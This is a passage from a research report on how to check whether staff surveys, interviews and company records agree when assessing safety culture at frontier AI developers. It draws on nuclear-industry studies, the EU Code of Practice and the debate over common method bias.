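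A researcher could use the NRC's approach to decide how many people to interview. Its inspectors plan to interview about 10 percent of the staff in most groups and 20 percent in the groups closest to the problem under investigation, choosing them at random from the rosters. In a team of 200, that would mean 20 to 40 interviews and leave at least 160 people for the survey. The inspectors also interview every group head and the managers above them. For a matrix, the researcher would need to analyze those managers separately. Otherwise, senior people would make up a much larger share of the interviews than of the survey, and that alone might make the interview results look more positive.

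Interviewers should not have seen the survey results. An interviewer who knows that a team scored badly may press its members harder for bad news and so find more of it. Nuclear practice is a poor model here. NRC inspectors read earlier assessments of the plant to decide which groups and traits need more attention, and they adjust their plan to resolve inconsistencies as they go. That is sensible for diagnosing a plant's problems, but it means the inspectors partly create the final agreement between methods. The NRC also advises interviewers to reword questions to suit the audience. In a matrix, that would make it hard to tell whether two teams differed or had just heard different questions.

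Scoring the records takes judgement too. A coder has to decide whether a logged complaint was about catastrophic risk, and whether a release was delayed because of a safety question or because the product wasn't finished. A coder who knows that staff gave very positive answers may interpret unclear records in the company's favour. The coders should therefore know neither the survey nor the interview results, and two of them should work separately so that the researcher can check how often they agree. They should also come from outside the company, though this is only a partial safeguard because the company's staff decide what goes into the log.

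Confidentiality is harder to protect in this design than in an ordinary survey, because interviewees describe particular incidents, and in a small team the details may identify them. NRC inspectors have to warn focus groups about this risk. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture* suggests limiting how many members of the assessment team can see who said what. At an AI company, the interviewers could give their notes to only one other person, who would rescore a sample to test reliability, and give everyone else only the scores.

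### What the EU Code requires

Much of the raw material for such a matrix appears in the EU Code, but not in a form that anyone could correlate. Signing the Code is voluntary but has a practical benefit, since regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers risk culture. Meta had said it would not sign, according to CSET.

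Under Measure 8.3 (quoted here from the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. Of the measure's seven "examples of indicators", the one about surveys is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. The one about conduct is that "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately".

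Another example is "not retaliating in any form" against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. Under the Code, retaliation includes demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. This example doesn't mention employees who complained only to their manager, although colleagues are most likely to see how those employees are treated. Separate EU law on whistleblowers still applies. The other four examples are leaders who set the right tone, open challenge of decisions, incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy.

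The seven items are only examples joined by "and/or", so a company could leave out the staff survey and still argue that it had met the measure. None of the seven mentions interviews. The example about reporting channels also combines two traits, whether staff use the channels and whether the company heeds what they report, so a single score could not show which was weak.

The Code would be more useful for the behavioral indicators. Signatories must track the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the EU's AI Office, on request, that they are following the Code. They must also keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. A regulator could use these records to find out which releases had open questions and what happened to those questions. Outsiders mostly could not, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and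 model reports, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticizes this limited disclosure for reducing public scrutiny.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't measure how a company responds to warnings. For example, a company has ten days to report that its model was involved in a death, counting from when it learns of the involvement. It could meet every such deadline even if it had ignored an employee who warned of the danger months earlier.

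METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these provisions into a policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based the draft on the Code and California's SB 53, and says it isn't a recommendation. In the draft, the company commits to "all" the items on its list, whereas the Code uses "and/or". One item is regularly surveying staff "and finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns". Promising that result, rather than just a survey, gives managers a reason to want good answers, and staff who know of the promise may feel obliged to give them.

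The parts of the draft that come from SB 53 are easier to measure. The law requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, and to send the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. A log of those updates would contain the dates needed for the response indicator, and the proportion of reports made anonymously would be the willingness indicator. Companies' published frameworks contain neither the log nor the proportion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75 percent for "speak-up culture" because its framework promises whistleblower protections, but those promises could not be used to fill any of the matrix's nine cells.

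### Borrowing from nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators already require something closer to a matrix. When serious performance problems lead the NRC to assess a plant's safety culture, its inspectors must use at least two methods to examine each trait, and at least two people must examine it independently. The NRC treats findings as valid if they are consistent across methods and as reliable if they are consistent across inspectors, which is very nearly Campbell and Fiske's distinction. In Canada, the CNSC requires nuclear power plants to assess their safety culture at least every five years, and its guidance recommends combining quantitative and qualitative methods.

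Neither regulator tests whether the traits can be told apart. Two of the NRC's ten traits, "questioning attitude" and "decision making", include the same paragraph about avoiding complacency. Inspectors who followed the list closely would find these two traits related at every plant because their definitions overlap. The CNSC recommends looking for common themes in the data and refining the scope as they emerge. That may well be the best way to understand a workplace, but it does not produce separate scores to correlate. Nuclear power has had to rely on researchers for such scores, and they compared four methods in 1994.

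Wasil and colleagues proposed adapting the nuclear industry's safety culture assessments for AI companies. The proposal is part of "affirmative safety", the idea that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their activities keep risks below set thresholds. Most of the evidence they discuss is technical, but they also include safety culture. They describe how teams of international experts assess it at nuclear facilities for the IAEA by observing work on site, reviewing documents, interviewing and surveying staff, and examining the organization's past decisions. They suggest that an AI company's safety case could require evidence of its safety culture or "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors.

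This proposal would cover all three methods in the matrix, and independent assessors could see records that companies don't publish. But it is only a paragraph long, and Wasil and colleagues don't say how to combine a good survey with a bad track record, or what score would be high enough. A matrix couldn't provide a passing score either, because correlations don't measure how high the scores are.

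Their main source for the nuclear method, the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), also had a different purpose. It presents assessment as an opportunity for an organization to learn rather than to find fault. Staff have reason to be frank if the worst outcome is a list of improvements. But if a low score could stop their company from releasing a model, and many of them own shares in the company, they would have a strong reason to give reassuring answers in both the survey and the interviews. A regulator that adopted the proposal would therefore need to give more weight to the records, or run a separate confidential assessment that doesn't affect the company's permission to operate.

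## How closely have the methods agreed in other industries?

A project in American nuclear power seems to be the closest anyone has come to such a matrix. Jacobs and Haber (1994), in *Organizational processes and nuclear power plant safety*, defined 20 dimensions of an organization that bear on safety and developed four methods for assessing them. Employees would answer a survey. Observers would mark each statement on a checklist about the plant yes or no. Interviewers would ask questions built around the 20 dimensions. The fourth method was a set of behaviorally anchored rating scales, which psychologists had used to assess individual workers and which Jacobs and Haber adapted to assess a whole plant.

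If every method covered every dimension, the matrix would have 80 measures, and 120 of its correlations would compare two methods on the same dimension. Nobody seems to have published any of those 120. Jacobs and Haber tried the methods at two plants to see whether they were feasible, and found the results encouraging. Two plants couldn't have shown much about agreement, because a correlation calculated from two plants is always 1 or −1, unless the plants have the same score on one of the measures.

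*Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability* (Haber, O'Brien and colleagues, 1991) describes trials of three methods at a fossil fuel plant and then at a nuclear one. The researchers traced how work flowed through the organization, watched key managers and classified what they did, and gave staff a questionnaire about the working environment. They wanted each method to supply what the others lacked, and did not aim to test whether the methods agreed. Staff in different units of the nuclear plant disagreed about how hazardous their jobs were but had identical views on the importance of safety. Haber and colleagues took this as a sign of a safety culture that the whole plant shared. That may be right, but if every unit has the same score, a researcher has no differences between units to correlate with other measures.

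Later work moved further from independent methods. *Safety culture management*, from the same line of research, describes an effort to rate plants using inspection reports the NRC already had. This is cheaper than visiting the plants, but a rater who relies on an inspector's report adds little to what the inspector saw.

Spain adopted the 1991 approach for its own plants, and the results there show how little a correlation can mean when organizations are alike. Badia, Navajas and Losilla (2020), in *Safety Culture in the Spanish Nuclear Power Plants*, analyzed surveys from 4,326 workers at three nuclear companies. The 10 to 15 percent of staff who took part in interviews and focus groups also filled in behaviorally anchored scales, choosing which of five graded examples best described their plant. The survey and one of these scales both asked about the importance of safety, and the averages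 were:

| Company | Survey, safety (1 to 7) | Anchored scale, attention to safety (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.94 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 5.91 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 5.86 | 4.44 |

The two methods rank the companies in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.96. Badia and colleagues didn't calculate that correlation, and it means little. If the companies were identical, chance would still produce differences at least as large as those on the anchored scale about 43 percent of the time. A more sensible reading is that both methods gave three companies high and nearly equal scores. The methods agree to that extent, though employees supplied the answers in both cases.

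### Surveys and records at American nuclear plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes studied far more plants. In the summer of 2010, a survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each American nuclear site. Of the 6,333 people invited, 3,031 (48 percent) replied. Morrow and colleagues could use 2,876 of the replies, which came from 63 sites (97 percent of those operating) and averaged 46 per site. The organizers had asked senior managers to announce the survey and encourage people to take part. This may have raised the response rate, but it also let staff know that their managers were interested in the results.

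The survey began with 110 statements, which staff rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Morrow and colleagues used half the replies to find which statements people tended to answer alike, dropped 50 statements, and checked the resulting groups on the other half. The remaining 60 statements formed nine factors: management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, prioritizing safety, and training quality. The average score across the 60 statements was 5.61, so most staff thought fairly well of their plant.

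The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 performance measures for 2010 and the same 11 for 2011. The data came from the NRC and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own body. On every measure a higher number is worse, so a negative correlation means that the survey and the records agree. These are the results for the overall survey score on seven of the measures:

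| Record | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations (safety complaints to the NRC) | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings linked to plant-wide weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

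(The paper's text differs slightly from its tables in places, giving −0.41 instead of −0.39 for the 2010 inspection findings, for example. All the correlations in this section are from the tables.)

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 21 are negative, meaning that sites where staff thought better of the safety culture tended to have better records. The records overlap, so these aren't 22 independent tests, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The relationship is modest, though. Even the strongest correlation, −0.45, leaves about 80 percent of the variation in chemical impurities unexplained.

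The correlations also vary a lot from one year to the next. The correlation with inspection findings weakened from −0.39 to −0.20, while the one with lost production strengthened. Some of this variation is chance. The two inspection figures are compatible, because with 63 sites the 95 percent range is about −0.16 to −0.58 for a correlation of −0.39 and about 0.05 to −0.43 for −0.20. Timing may also matter, because staff answered the survey between June and August 2010, when about half of that year's events had already happened. People at a plant with two emergency shutdowns in the spring might well have rated it lower in July. The 2011 records are a better test of whether a survey can predict trouble, and Morrow and colleagues found the 2011 correlations generally weaker and less consistent.

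Worker accidents had the weakest relationship with the survey results, although many studies in other industries use accidents as their main measure of safety. The relationship may have been weak because the survey asked mostly about nuclear safety rather than everyday workplace hazards such as falls.

### The results as a partial matrix

Morrow and colleagues didn't set out to build a matrix, and they had no interviews. But some of their survey factors have a rough counterpart in the records, so it is possible to read part of their data as one. The pairings below are not theirs. Willingness to raise concerns goes with allegations, because staff who can speak freely inside the plant have less reason to complain to the NRC. Questioning attitude, which covers whether people promptly identify and report problems, goes with inspection findings about how the plant identified and resolved problems.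 Training quality goes with human error. Each cell gives the correlation for 2010 and then for 2011, with the matching pairs in bold:

| Survey factor | Allegations | Findings on handling of problems | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to raise concerns | **−0.16, −0.38** | −0.24, −0.18 | −0.37, −0.16 |
| Questioning attitude | −0.41, −0.48 | **−0.37, −0.19** | −0.28, −0.19 |
| Training quality | 0.04, −0.07 | −0.25, −0.15 | **−0.19, −0.25** |

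Campbell and Fiske's second criterion is that each bold figure should be stronger than the other figures for the same year in its row and column. Of the six bold figures, only the 2011 one for training and human error meets it. The most awkward result is that questioning attitude predicted allegations better in both years than willingness to raise concerns, which ought to be the best predictor.

The 2010 figures for allegations deserve less weight than they seem to. Sites averaged 6 allegations that year, but one had 66. That site accounts for about four fifths of the variation between sites, so the 2010 correlations depend mostly on how its staff answered the survey. In 2011 the highest count was 16, and the correlations for the two factors were much closer together, at −0.38 and −0.48.

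Unreliability in the site averages explains part of the remaining gap. Morrow and colleagues report how much the site averages differed compared with how much staff at the same site differed. Those figures imply that a site's average has a reliability of about 0.51 for willingness to raise concerns and 0.62 for questioning attitude. Correcting for this changes the 2011 correlations to about −0.53 and −0.61, which are too close to show that either factor is the better match. The data therefore don't show that the survey poorly measured willingness to raise concerns, or that its measure captured anything distinct from a questioning attitude.

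The third criterion is even harder to meet. It requires each measure to correlate more strongly with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits in the same survey. None of the three factors comes close to meeting it. Willingness to raise concerns correlates at 0.76 with questioning attitude and 0.64 with training quality, but at most 0.38 in absolute value with allegations. The highest correlation between any two factors in the survey is 0.93, between management commitment and decision-making.

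Plants that are good at one aspect of safety may also be good at the others, but that can't fully explain the correlation of 0.93. The two site averages have reliabilities of roughly 0.80 and 0.70, so if their errors were independent, the correlation could hardly exceed 0.75. But the same 46 or so people supplied both averages, so a site whose sample happened to include more contented people would have scored too high on both.

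Personal responsibility for safety was the only factor that stood apart from the rest, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.48. This is limited evidence that it is distinct, because nearly everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average answer was 6.54 out of 7. The factor also had little relationship with most of the records. People seem to rate their own attitudes more generously than their employer's, so asking staff at an AI company whether *they* take catastrophic risk seriously would reveal little.

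Morrow and colleagues also used all nine factors together to predict each record. For allegations in 2011, the factors accounted for 48 percent of the variation. This looks far better than any single correlation, partly because nine unrelated factors would account for about 15 percent by chance with 63 sites. Adjusting for this gives 39 percent. Some of the results for individual factors are also hard to believe. With the other factors held constant, sites where staff said that safety had *higher* priority received more allegations. Such results are common when predictors overlap this heavily, which is a good reason not to read much into any one factor.

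The NRC's own records had already shown some agreement with each other. In *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, Joe and Blackwood (2006) compared allegations at 64 sites from 2001 to 2004 with a database of human performance problems. They treated allegations as a sign of whether staff felt free to raise concerns. Sites with more human performance problems in one year usually had more allegations the next, even after allowing for how many allegations they already had. Allegations also predicted later human performance problems.

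This is evidence that something lasting at a plant affects both records. But Joe and Blackwood did not use surveys or interviews, and the two records may not be fully independent, since an allegation can give inspectors a reason to look for problems. They called the analysis preliminary, and the significance tests they reported for these predictions don't show how strong the relationships were.

### Surveys and observed behavior

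The NRC's records mostly cover what went wrong. Researchers have also watched people at work, which has produced the highest correlations in this field and some of the least convincing.

*Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) describes a study of a packaging factory with 540 staff. The factory trained 48 employees to observe their colleagues for 10 to 20 minutes every working day, using a checklist of safe and unsafe acts. A behavior counted as safe only if everyone in the group was doing it safely. Staff also answered a 50-item safety climate survey at the start of the program and a year later. Cooper and Phillips grouped the survey's scales into two factors and compared them with the percentage of safe behavior in six departments. The first factor included managers' attitudes, the pace of work and the level of risk, and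 the second included the standing of safety staff and whether working safely helped people win promotion.

The two factors correlated with observed behavior at 0.88 and 0.99 in the first year, and at 0.90 and 0.66 in the second. The 0.66 correlation was not statistically significant, because with six departments a correlation must be about 0.81 or higher to reach significance.

These numbers are far higher than any in the nuclear data, but there are reasons to doubt that they reflect safety climate. With only six departments, the 95 percent range for the 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The departments also did very different work. In the first year, observers recorded 27 percent safe behavior in casting and 74 percent in the non-production offices, using a different checklist in each. The survey included questions about risk, and office staff would probably have reported less of it than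 casting staff whatever the company's attitude to safety. Perceived risk was the scale on which departments differed most. The correlation may largely show that offices are safer than the factory floor.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, saw this problem in many surveys. They left out questions about how hazardous a job is because they reasoned that a job's risk is weak evidence of whether the employer prioritizes safety. Scores on their survey were related to incidents that organizations had recorded before and after the survey. For past incidents, the relationship was nearly twice as strong for workgroups as for individuals, although the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging over a group should strengthen the relationship because it removes some of the quirks of individual respondents.

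A fairer test of the factory survey is whether a department's score rose when its behavior improved, because this compares each department with itself. The correlation between changes in score and changes in behavior was 0.56, which was not significant. Safe behavior rose from 46 to 93 percent among engineers but fell from 69 to 52 percent in the coating department, even though the coating department's survey scores rose slightly. Cooper and Phillips concluded that changes in perceptions need not match changes in behavior. But the factory had replaced items on the checklists during the year, and with only six departments the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.94, so the result is too weak to show whether the two methods agree.

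Even the factory's records disagreed. In the later phases of the program, observers recorded lower percentages of safe behavior, while reported accidents fell from 69 in the second phase to 46 in the fourth. The new checklists may have been harder, or the earlier improvements may have taken time to reduce accidents.

Other studies found no clear relationship. According to Cooper and Phillips, Glendon and Litherland compared a climate survey with observed behavior in road construction and found no direct link. Glendon and Litherland observed the crews in five-minute periods over a single day, so they may have had too little data. Alternatively, the two methods may have measured different things. Mearns and colleagues compared surveys with accident records at 13 offshore oil and gas installations. Morrow and colleagues report that the correlations were in the expected direction but not significant.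 Neal and Griffin followed workgroups for five years and found that safety behavior predicted the next year's accidents but safety climate did not. They argued that climate affects accidents only indirectly, by changing how people behave.

These null results matter because small studies are easier to publish when they find strong correlations. This is less of a concern for the nuclear survey because it covered nearly every site in the country and Morrow and colleagues reported all the correlations, including the weak ones.

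### Gaps in what the methods cover

Hospitals have produced the most research on safety culture assessment, but very little of it can show whether methods agree. *Dimensions of safety culture* (Churruca, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 694 studies and found that 663 (95.5 percent) used only surveys. Another 19 combined surveys with other methods, and 12 used only qualitative methods such as interviews. Five studies included observation, and five analyzed documents.

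Churruca and colleagues sorted the content of all these methods into 11 themes, including leadership, teamwork, openness and staff well-being. No single method or survey covered all 11. Half of the surveys covered the priority of safety, and 44 percent covered willingness to report and freedom from blame. Each of these two themes appeared in only two of the 12 purely qualitative studies. The themes are close to two of the traits that matter most for AI companies. If a researcher studied either trait with a ready-made survey and a ready-made interview from this literature, at least one of them would probably not cover it.

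Interviews brought up subjects that the surveys had missed, such as improvisation and outside pressure on staff. This is a good reason to use interviews, but it doesn't show that the two methods agree. One hospital study in the review compared survey scores with focus groups' views on which aspects of safety culture should have priority. The survey measured how good each aspect was, while the focus groups discussed how much it mattered, so the results might not have matched even if both methods were perfectly accurate.

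The surveys vary widely. The review found 88 of them, and researchers had used 62 only once. Two hospitals with different scores may therefore have answered different questions. Anyone designing a survey for AI companies would do better to stick to one version, even if it has faults.

### What to expect at AI companies

The nuclear study is the best guide to how closely a staff survey might agree with company records. Most of the correlations between the survey's overall score and the records were between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. An AI study that found similar correlations would have done about as well as the nuclear industry, which has better data. A correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 would be a reason to check whether the companies differed in some obvious way that affected both measures, as the factory's departments did.

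Other industries offer no good estimate of how closely surveys and interviews agree. Jacobs and Haber used both methods but apparently never published a correlation, and the Spanish results come from only three companies. A researcher might expect surveys to agree more closely with interviews than with records, because employees are the source for both surveys and interviews. Some of that extra agreement would come from the shared source and not from the culture.

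Separating one trait from another will probably be the harder part. A carefully tested survey at 63 nuclear sites couldn't clearly distinguish willingness to raise concerns from a questioning attitude, so a first study of AI companies probably won't distinguish willingness to raise concerns from response to warnings. It might reasonably aim to show that some general quality of the safety culture appears in the results of more than one method.

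There are reasons to expect even less agreement at AI companies than in nuclear power. American nuclear plants do much the same work and use common definitions to record events such as unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC adjusts the shutdown count for how long the reactor was running. Frontier developers have no common measure of a postponed release, and each would decide for itself what to log as a concern. Morrow and colleagues could also rely on random samples from staff lists, whereas an outside group such as AIWI has to find volunteers. If the most worried staff volunteer at one company and the most loyal at another, the survey will disagree with the records even if the records are accurate.

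The same survey and records could, however, produce higher correlations at AI companies if those companies differ more in how they treat danger than nuclear plants do. Nuclear plants have had the same regulator and industry body for decades, which may have made them more alike, and methods rarely agree about small differences. Nobody yet knows whether AI companies differ more. Morrow and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other industries, so 0.2 to 0.4 is better treated as a first guess than as a standard an AI study has to meet.

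## How can a shared method make measures agree?

In the American nuclear survey, sites' scores for management commitment and decision-making correlated at 0.93, partly because the same people supplied both. When one person answers two sets of questions in the same questionnaire, the answers can correlate for several reasons unrelated to actual conditions in the workplace.

### Why one person's answers go together

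One such influence is halo, the tendency to rate particular qualities in line with an overall impression. An engineer who admires her company's leaders may give them high marks for handling complaints without knowing how they handled any. *Methodology Review* describes a study in which supervisors rated employees on several aspects of performance. The ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, but at only 0.12 after the researcher statistically removed each supervisor's overall rating of the employee. The drop probably overstates the halo, because some employees really are good at most things and the calculation also removes that. A pooled analysis of eleven other studies attributed 30 percent of the variation in performance ratings to halo.

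People also like to look good. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which judges rated how desirable it would seem to agree with each statement in a personality test. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with how likely people were to agree. Agreeing with a statement such as "I was ready to tell someone with authority if I thought a model posed a catastrophic risk" would presumably be rated very desirable.

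Respondents may habitually agree with any statement, or habitually choose the ends or the middle of the scale. In consumer research, five such habits accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the size of correlations between 14 measures. Survey designers often reverse some statements to counter habitual agreement, but the reversed statements may correlate with each other simply because they are all negative.

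Mood can have a similar effect. An employee who has just received a pay rise may answer everything cheerfully. The surrounding questions can also affect how closely two answers agree. In one experiment, people rated how favorable an outcome was and how fair it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.10 when the questions appeared among positive ones and at 0.50 when they appeared among negative ones.

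Fear of being identified is different because it can last for years and affect a whole team. Someone who thinks managers could trace her answers has a reason to give safe ones throughout.

This difference matters for AI companies because a matrix would mostly compare averages for teams or companies. Individual moods and habits of agreement largely cancel out in an average of 50 people, unless one company employs more agreeable people than another. Fear doesn't cancel out if everyone on the team feels it. Errors that colleagues share are therefore the most likely to distort a matrix of averages.

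### Surveys and interviews both depend on employees

An interview avoids habitual agreement because it has no list of statements to agree with. But in both methods the employee decides what to reveal. Someone who hides an ignored warning on a questionnaire can also hide it from an interviewer by choosing a different example. Interview answers may even be less accurate, since Podsakoff and colleagues list an interviewer's presence among the conditions that discourage accurate answers.

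AI company staff may give answers that are too favorable because they fear retaliation, own shares in the company, or believe in its mission. The anonymous disclosures to journalists that AIWI counted are some direct evidence of this fear of retaliation, but they don't show how common it is or whether it changes what staff tell researchers.

The effect of shares and mission on what staff say is an inference. Employees whose savings depend on the company's value have a reason not to describe it as reckless, even in confidence. People who took the job to make AI safer may find it painful to conclude that their employer is careless. But belief in the mission could also make staff more critical, because they might judge the company against its own promises.

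Like any shared error, these pressures distort a correlation across companies only if they are stronger at some companies than at others. This could happen if most staff at one developer hold valuable shares and few at another do.

### How much the method adds

A simple model shows how much such pressures can change the correlations in a matrix. It treats each score as a sum:

score = trait part + method part + error

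Schmitt and Stults prefer this approach to older ways of analyzing a matrix, partly because it lets a researcher estimate the parts separately for each measure. The strength of each part is called its loading. If the scores, traits and methods are all on a standard scale, squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from that part.

This invented example has two traits, willingness to raise concerns and response to warnings, which correlate at 0.3. Every measure has a trait loading of 0.6 and a method loading of 0.5, so the trait accounts for 36 percent of the variation, the method for 25 percent and random error for the remaining 39 percent. The method parts of the survey and the interview correlate at 0.5 because some of the same pressures affect both. Traits, methods and errors are otherwise unrelated.

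The correlation between two scores is the sum of a trait part and a method part. The trait part is the product of their trait loadings and the correlation between the traits, and the method part is the product of their method loadings and the correlation between the methods. For two traits in the same survey, the trait part is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.108, and the method part is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25.

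| Scores compared | Trait part | Method part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits, same survey | 0.108 | 0.250 | 0.358 |
| Same trait, survey and interview | 0.360 | 0.125 | 0.485 |
| Different traits, survey and interview | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.233 |

The two traits appear to correlate at 0.36 in the survey, although the trait part alone would give 0.11. Because the survey and interview methods overlap, their measures of the same trait appear to correlate at 0.49 instead of 0.36. The overlap also raises the correlation between different traits across the two methods from 0.11 to 0.23. It adds 0.125 to both correlations, so the margin between them stays at 0.25. Campbell and Fiske could therefore compare a validity (the same-trait correlation) with its baseline (the different-trait correlation) even when the methods were not independent.

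The overlap between the survey and interview methods does help the measures pass Campbell and Fiske's more demanding criterion, that two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than one method's scores for different traits. If the methods had nothing in common, the same-trait correlation would be 0.360 and the different-trait correlation 0.358, which are almost equal. The overlap raises the same-trait correlation to 0.485 and leaves the other unchanged, so the measures seem to pass comfortably.

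Suppose also that company records measure the trait as well as the interviews do, but share no method part with the survey. The survey would then correlate at 0.36 with the records and 0.49 with the interviews. A researcher would be wrong to trust the higher figure more, because the trait accounts for all of the 0.36 but only about three quarters of the 0.49.

### Self-reported behavior and recorded accidents

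In the meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues summarize, safety culture surveys correlated more strongly with self-reported safe behavior (0.43 to 0.61) than with accidents and injuries (−0.22 to −0.39), which is consistent with a shared-method effect. Ignoring the sign, the midpoint of the first range is about 1.7 times that of the second.

A shared method could produce a gap of that size. Podsakoff and colleagues collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses in organizational research and compared those where one source rated both variables with those where different sources rated each one. When both variables were positive, such as job satisfaction and good performance, the same-source correlations were on average 1.65 times as large. The middle 60 percent of these ratios fell between 1.09 and 2.18.

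But the gap in the safety research has other explanations. If culture affects accidents only by changing behavior, a survey should predict behavior better than it predicts accidents, even if every measure is free of bias. Careful workplaces may also record minor injuries that careless ones ignore, which would further weaken the survey's correlation with accidents.

Chance alone could also account for much of the gap. Accidents are rare, so a site's count for one year is a poor measure of its underlying risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that culture has a true correlation of 0.5, in absolute value, with both safe behavior and accident risk. Suppose also that the survey is perfectly reliable, while self-reported behavior has a reliability of 0.85 and the accident count has a reliability of 0.40. The observed correlations would be 0.46 and 0.32, each within its published range, even though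 the example includes no shared method.

A better test would keep the outcome the same and change only who reports it. Researchers could compare a survey with employees' accounts of how often they follow a procedure, and then with observers' counts of the same behavior. Even then, a lower correlation with the observers' counts could mean that the observers missed some of the behavior. Podsakoff and colleagues' ratios have the same weakness, because a coworker may rate an employee's behavior less accurately than the employee does. That would lower the correlation between sources even if the employee's answers were unbiased.

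### The dispute over its size

Podsakoff and colleagues use the term "common method bias" for distortion that arises because measures share a method, and they think it is serious and widespread. Seven published analyses applied versions of the three-part model to existing data, mostly multitrait-multimethod matrices. In these analyses, traits accounted for an average of 41 percent of the variation in scores, methods for 24 percent and random error for 33 percent. The method share ranged from 18 to 32 percent, so the 25 percent in the invented example is realistic.

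Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, accept that shared method variance exists but argue that it rarely changes a study's conclusions. They argue mainly that random error weakens correlations and so offsets the inflation caused by a shared method. In a simulation they cite, measures with reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.90 gave misleadingly high correlations only when the shared method accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation. They also examined 1,710 studies in human resource management and found that the studies' statistical tests rarely detected a serious problem.

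The invented example gives both sides some support. The true correlation between the two traits was 0.30. Error lowered it to 0.11 in the survey, and shared method then raised it to 0.36. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so a researcher who took 0.36 as the true correlation would not be far wrong. But this depends on the traits being related. If their true correlation were zero, error would have nothing to weaken, and the survey would still show a correlation of 0.25.

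Podsakoff and colleagues reply that the tests behind the reassuring findings are poor. The most popular, Harman's single-factor test, checks whether one factor accounts for more than half of the variation in all the answers. Suppose a survey produced nine scores like those in the example, with every pair of traits correlating at 0.3. The largest factor would account for about 43 percent of the variation, so the survey would pass, even though shared method had more than tripled the correlations. In another simulation, a more elaborate test, which adds an unmeasured method factor to the model, was right only about 41 percent of the time about whether shared method variance was present.

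This criticism weakens the evidence from the 1,710 studies but not the argument about random error. Bozionelos and Simmering's standard is also too lenient for a safety culture matrix. They ask whether shared method would lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion about a relationship, such as finding one that doesn't exist. But a matrix depends on comparing the sizes of correlations, such as 0.49 with 0.36, and a method share of 25 percent is enough to affect those comparisons.

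The industrial psychologist Paul Spector objects to the idea of a common method effect. In *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006), he doubted that a method inflates correlations to any significant degree and proposed dropping the term "common method variance". More recently, he has held that biases are real but differ from measure to measure. Spector, Rosen and other colleagues argued that influences shared by two measures raise their correlation, while influences on only one of them lower it.

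In *Are Biasing Factors Idiosyncratic to Measures?*, Spector, Gray and Rosen (2023) tested this on questionnaires about conflict with colleagues, obstacles at work and workload. They surveyed 276 people twice, surveyed another 439 after trying to change the mood of some of them, and compared the answers of 161 employees with those of their supervisors. According to *Method Variance*, a post on Spector's blog, people who tend to assume that others harm them on purpose reported more conflict, but this tendency did not seem to affect the other two questionnaires. None of the influences they studied seemed to affect the workload questionnaire. If a shared format were enough to create bias, all three questionnaires should have been affected.

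Spector's view is less reassuring for a matrix than it may seem. The margin in the invented example survived because the method part was equally strong for every trait. Fear would probably distort answers about raising concerns more than answers about other traits, which would have the same effect as coaching staff on that topic. If the method loading were 0.7 for raising concerns in both the survey and the interview, and 0.5 for the other trait, the margin would grow from 0.25 to 0.32.

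Campbell himself had doubts about the additive model. In 1967, he and his colleague O'Connell noticed that using the same method raised correlations most for traits that were already closely related and hardly at all for unrelated ones, whereas the additive model predicts the same increase for every pair. They considered the possibility that correlations within one method are about right and that using different methods weakens them. For example, two related traits might correlate at 0.5 within a survey and 0.3 between a survey and an interview, while two unrelated traits correlate at zero in both.

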